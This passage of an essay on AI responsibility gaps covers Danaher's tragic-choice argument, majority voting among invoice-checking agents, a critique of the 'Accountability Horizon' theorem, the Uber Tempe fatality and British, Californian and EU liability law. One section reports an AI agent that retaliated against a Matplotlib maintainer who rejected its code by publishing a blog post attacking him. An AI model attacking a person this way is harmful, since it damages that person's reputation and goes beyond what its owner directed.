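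Part of the disagreement may come from the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, one about knowledge and one about control. Separating the two could help in the case of the commander with the well-tested weapon, because she controlled its launch but had no reason to foresee what it would do.

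### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that people should sometimes want a responsibility gap. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, one aged 50 and the other 80. Whatever she does, she fails someone she had a duty to save. She can deceive herself that the choice is easy, make it and live with the distress, or hand it to a colleague, who then suffers instead. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But this relieves no one if people then trace the decision back to the doctor and blame her, so Danaher thinks they should leave the gap open.

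The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't remove responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are responsible for getting a machine to do it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it could not have been, and that people shouldn't have been blamed for tragic choices in the first place. But if that last point is right, the doctor deserves no blame even if she decides alone, and the machine mainly protects her from her own guilt and other people's unfair blame.

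Companies could also abuse the argument. Danaher discusses Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertisements on its site by citing the complexity of its automated system, although it controlled the system and made money from the advertisements. He would require people to ask openly, before delegating a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether the system is reliable. If a delegated decision still caused serious, unexpected harm, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims.

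A family might accept that nobody was to blame for a death and still want to know why the machine prioritized another patient. Danaher thinks an opaque system could sometimes be better, because it spares people from confronting the trade-off. That would relieve the doctor but leave the family without an explanation. A hospital could instead publish the rule its machine follows and tell staff that nobody will blame them for the result, which would leave a gap in culpability but not in accountability.

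### A payment that only one agent would have made

Blame was hard to assign in large organisations long before machine learning, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car with a driver, a manufacturer, a software company and a separate machine-learning supplier. The car's software learns from other drivers' journeys, and public agencies set the technical standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. Any of these parties might have a good excuse for a crash that they could have prevented together.

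Like List's three company directors, a group of agents can even do something that most of its members judged to be wrong. Suppose a shop uses three agents to check invoices and pays only if the goods have arrived and the price matches the contract. The agents vote on each condition separately:

| Agent | Have the goods arrived? | Is the price right? | Would it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
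| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The shop therefore pays, although only A would have paid.

Now suppose the invoice is a fraud. The goods never arrived and the price is wrong. The payment required both B's mistake about the goods and C's mistake about the price, but either agent alone would have refused the invoice. A would have paid but could not have carried either vote alone. If the three were employees, B and C could each truthfully say they had judged the payment wrong.

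A person chose the voting rule, however, and its effects are predictable. Suppose each agent gets each condition wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about a condition with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The shop could instead ask each agent whether to pay and follow the majority:

| Result | Voting on each condition | Voting on whether to pay |
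|---|---|---|
| Pays an invoice that fails both conditions | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Refuses a valid invoice | 5.5% | 9.5% |

Whoever chose to vote on each condition accepted more than twice the risk of paying a fraud like this one in exchange for fewer disputes with honest suppliers. That choice may be sensible, but whoever made it can answer for it. The calculation also assumes that the agents make mistakes independently, which they probably won't if they run on the same model.

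This solution works only if someone chose how the group decides. When rival shops' pricing agents end up charging high prices by reacting to one another, nobody made that choice. Each shopkeeper can answer only for letting her own agent set prices unsupervised.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no way of dividing responsibility is legitimate. They propose four axioms:

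1. Attributability: members bear responsibility only if their actions affected the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: a member's share of the responsibility can't exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop between people and AI. In the hospital example, the loop has three members. A diagnostic model passes its findings to a second model that recommends treatment, and a doctor reviews the recommendation and sends updates back to the diagnostic model.

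Each AI agent's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. Let *L* be the lowest score in the loop, here 0.175.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint results with a probability above 1 − *L*, because everyone's prediction depends on at least one agent that they can't fully predict. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − *L*, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1. Attributability rules out giving the remainder to anyone outside the loop, since the theorem concerns outcomes that only its members affect. The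 axioms therefore contradict one another when

*L* > 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667. The contradiction doesn't need the non-vacuity axiom. Their examples, which use invented numbers, come out as follows:

| Loop of three | *L* | Most responsibility the members can bear | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 2.475 | None |
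| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | None |
| The same trading system with more autonomy | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |

If officials review an AI system's work but the system doesn't respond to them, there is no loop, and the theorem doesn't apply no matter how autonomous the system is.

The model also makes strong assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour has to be a mixture, or close to one, of a part that follows human wishes and a part that doesn't. The feedback has to settle into a single stable result, which a price war might never do. Who influences whom has to stay fixed, and members must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but these tests only confirm that the program follows the formulas and provide no evidence about real organisations.

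The foreseeability axiom is hard to accept even without AI. If a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he can foresee a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger. If the stranger dies, the axiom would give the man at most a sixth of the responsibility and assign the rest to nobody. Courts more often ask whether a person should have foreseen the risk and, if so, can hold that person liable for all of the harm.

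The limit on foresight is also doubtful. If a trading system loses money on 95% of days, a supervisor can foresee a loss tomorrow with 95% confidence without understanding any of its trades. A formula in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes how common an outcome is, but the limit they derive from it does not. They also consider only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, which excludes the manager who set up the loop and could have shut it down. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that real organisations will reach a point where nobody can answer for the harm they do.

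Shared liability would avoid the contradiction even if the limit on foresight were right. Suppose three companies run the more autonomous trading system and it causes $90,000 of damage. If each company's share were capped at 30%, the victims could claim $27,000 from each, or $81,000 in all, and nobody would owe the other $9,000. Under joint and several liability, an old rule in accident law, they can collect the full $90,000 from any one of the companies, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The rule doesn't divide the debt by what each company could foresee, so no part of it is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this solution and suggest assigning responsibility to groups as well as individuals. Shared liability works better for compensation than for blame, because a company can owe the whole debt without deserving all of the blame.

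### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, the company had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system.

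The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

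The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the public focused on operators who had limited control over complicated automated systems.

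Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had assigned her uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, as Bainbridge had warned decades earlier. A distracted driver and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk were both foreseeable, so this was not the responsibility gap Matthias described. Uber and several people could have prevented the death, but the criminal courts punished only Vasquez. The clearest gap was in active responsibility, because nobody at Uber had made sure before the crash that the car would be safe if its driver looked away.

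### An agent whose owner stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the code because the project wants every contribution vouched for by a person who understands it. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of guarding his position.

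The agent later apologised. Its owner eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to attack him. The owner also said that the agent worked with very little supervision, under written instructions that encouraged it to stand its ground.

There is a reasonable case for blaming the owner even though, as Matthias would point out, the owner didn't predict the post. Anyone who tells an agent to stand its ground, gives it a blog and stops watching can expect it to pick a fight with someone. But Shambaugh didn't know who the owner was. Leibo and colleagues warn that people may deliberately hide who controls an agent behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks, and here an unsigned account was enough. Without a name, Shambaugh could not sue anyone or check the owner's story.

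Knowing the owner doesn't guarantee a prompt explanation either, as OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach showed.

### Three legal answers

Lawmakers have decided which people or companies should answer for the harm a machine does, and have mostly avoided asking whether the machine itself could be responsible or be a legal person.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to addressing Elish's concern. Each self-driving car must have an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, though they must take over if the car gives them enough warning. A company that hides or misstates safety information commits a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Inspectors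 can investigate accidents to find the causes, without assigning blame. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The scheme would not have protected Vasquez, because its immunity covers authorised cars and hers was a test vehicle that she was supposed to supervise.

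Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The second defence leaves room for much of Matthias's argument, since a defendant can say that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. The law creates no new right to compensation. The owner of the Matplotlib agent could not simply blame the agent, but Shambaugh would still have to find the owner and prove an ordinary legal claim, such as defamation.

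The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when the technology's complexity would make the case excessively difficult to prove. Companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, the arrangement to which the Accountability Horizon does not apply.

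A maintainer in Shambaugh's position would probably get nothing under the European rules. They cover death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not damage to someone's reputation. They exempt free software supplied outside a business. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

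| What may be missing | Britain | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Closed for most road accidents, through insurers | Narrowed, by removing one defence | Mostly closed for the harms it covers |
| Culpability | Partly closed, for companies that mislead regulators | Open, except that autonomy is no excuse in a civil case | Open, because fault doesn't matter |
| Moral accountability | Partly closed, if inspectors find the cause | Open | Partly closed, if a court orders disclosure |
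| Public accountability | Partly closed, through inspectors and the regulator | Open | Open |
| Active responsibility | Mostly closed, because a named company must keep the car safe | Some added incentive to take care | A stronger incentive to take care |

Compensation is the easiest of these to provide, because a law can make someone pay whether or not they did wrong. Blame doesn't work that way, because a law that named a person to punish for every accident would punish some people who had done nothing wrong, which is the injustice Sparrow feared for commanders. For harms that no reasonable person could have prevented, it may be better to leave the culpability gap open and make sure victims get money and an explanation. Britain's approach does this best, but it depends on every car having a company responsible for it, and nothing comparable exists for an agent that anyone can download and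 run.

### Measuring the gaps

Königs and Matthias disagree partly about how often responsibility gaps occur, which researchers could measure. They could collect serious incidents involving autonomous systems and ask independent panels whether anyone had neglected a precaution that was reasonable at the time. The panels should also judge similar cases that ended without harm, and should judge every case before learning its outcome, because people find carelessness more easily once they know that something went wrong. About 385 incidents would be enough to estimate the proportion of harms with nobody to blame to within five percentage points. Königs would be right that gaps are rare if the panels found a careless person or company in nearly every case, while Matthias's worry would be justified if they found none in a third of the harms.

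Champagne and Königs also disagree about whether gaps make people less careful. Researchers could test this using the new European rules, which cover injuries but not damage to reputation. If liability makes companies take more care, injuries from their products should fall after December 2026 relative to reputational harms from the same products. Researchers would have to allow for changes in the technology and in how readily people report each kind of harm.

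An investigator could take a random sample of 200 agents that, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, had contacted strangers online, and count how many of their owners she could identify within a week. Repeating the count after a country introduced a register of agents would show whether the register worked, or whether the owners most likely to cause trouble had stayed off it.

The Accountability Horizon depends on a claim about foresight that researchers can test directly. Members of a real feedback loop could record daily forecasts of its results. If they regularly predicted harms with confidence above 1 − *L*, and those predictions proved correct, the limit would be wrong.

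Danaher's proposal needs a different kind of trial. Hospitals that already ration a treatment could compare decisions by doctors, by a machine and by lottery, and measure staff distress and how well families accept the result. Danaher concedes that a lottery can sometimes spare people the burden of choosing. If a lottery spared them as well as the machine did, and families found it easier to understand, there would be little reason to use the machine for those choices.

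Measurement cannot settle how much control a person needs before they deserve blame. But people who set a demanding standard for cases involving autonomous systems should apply it to similar cases without such systems, such as an employer whose trained and trusted driver causes a crash. If they would make the employer pay for the damage but not blame her, they have a reason to treat the owner of a well-tested autonomous system the same way.
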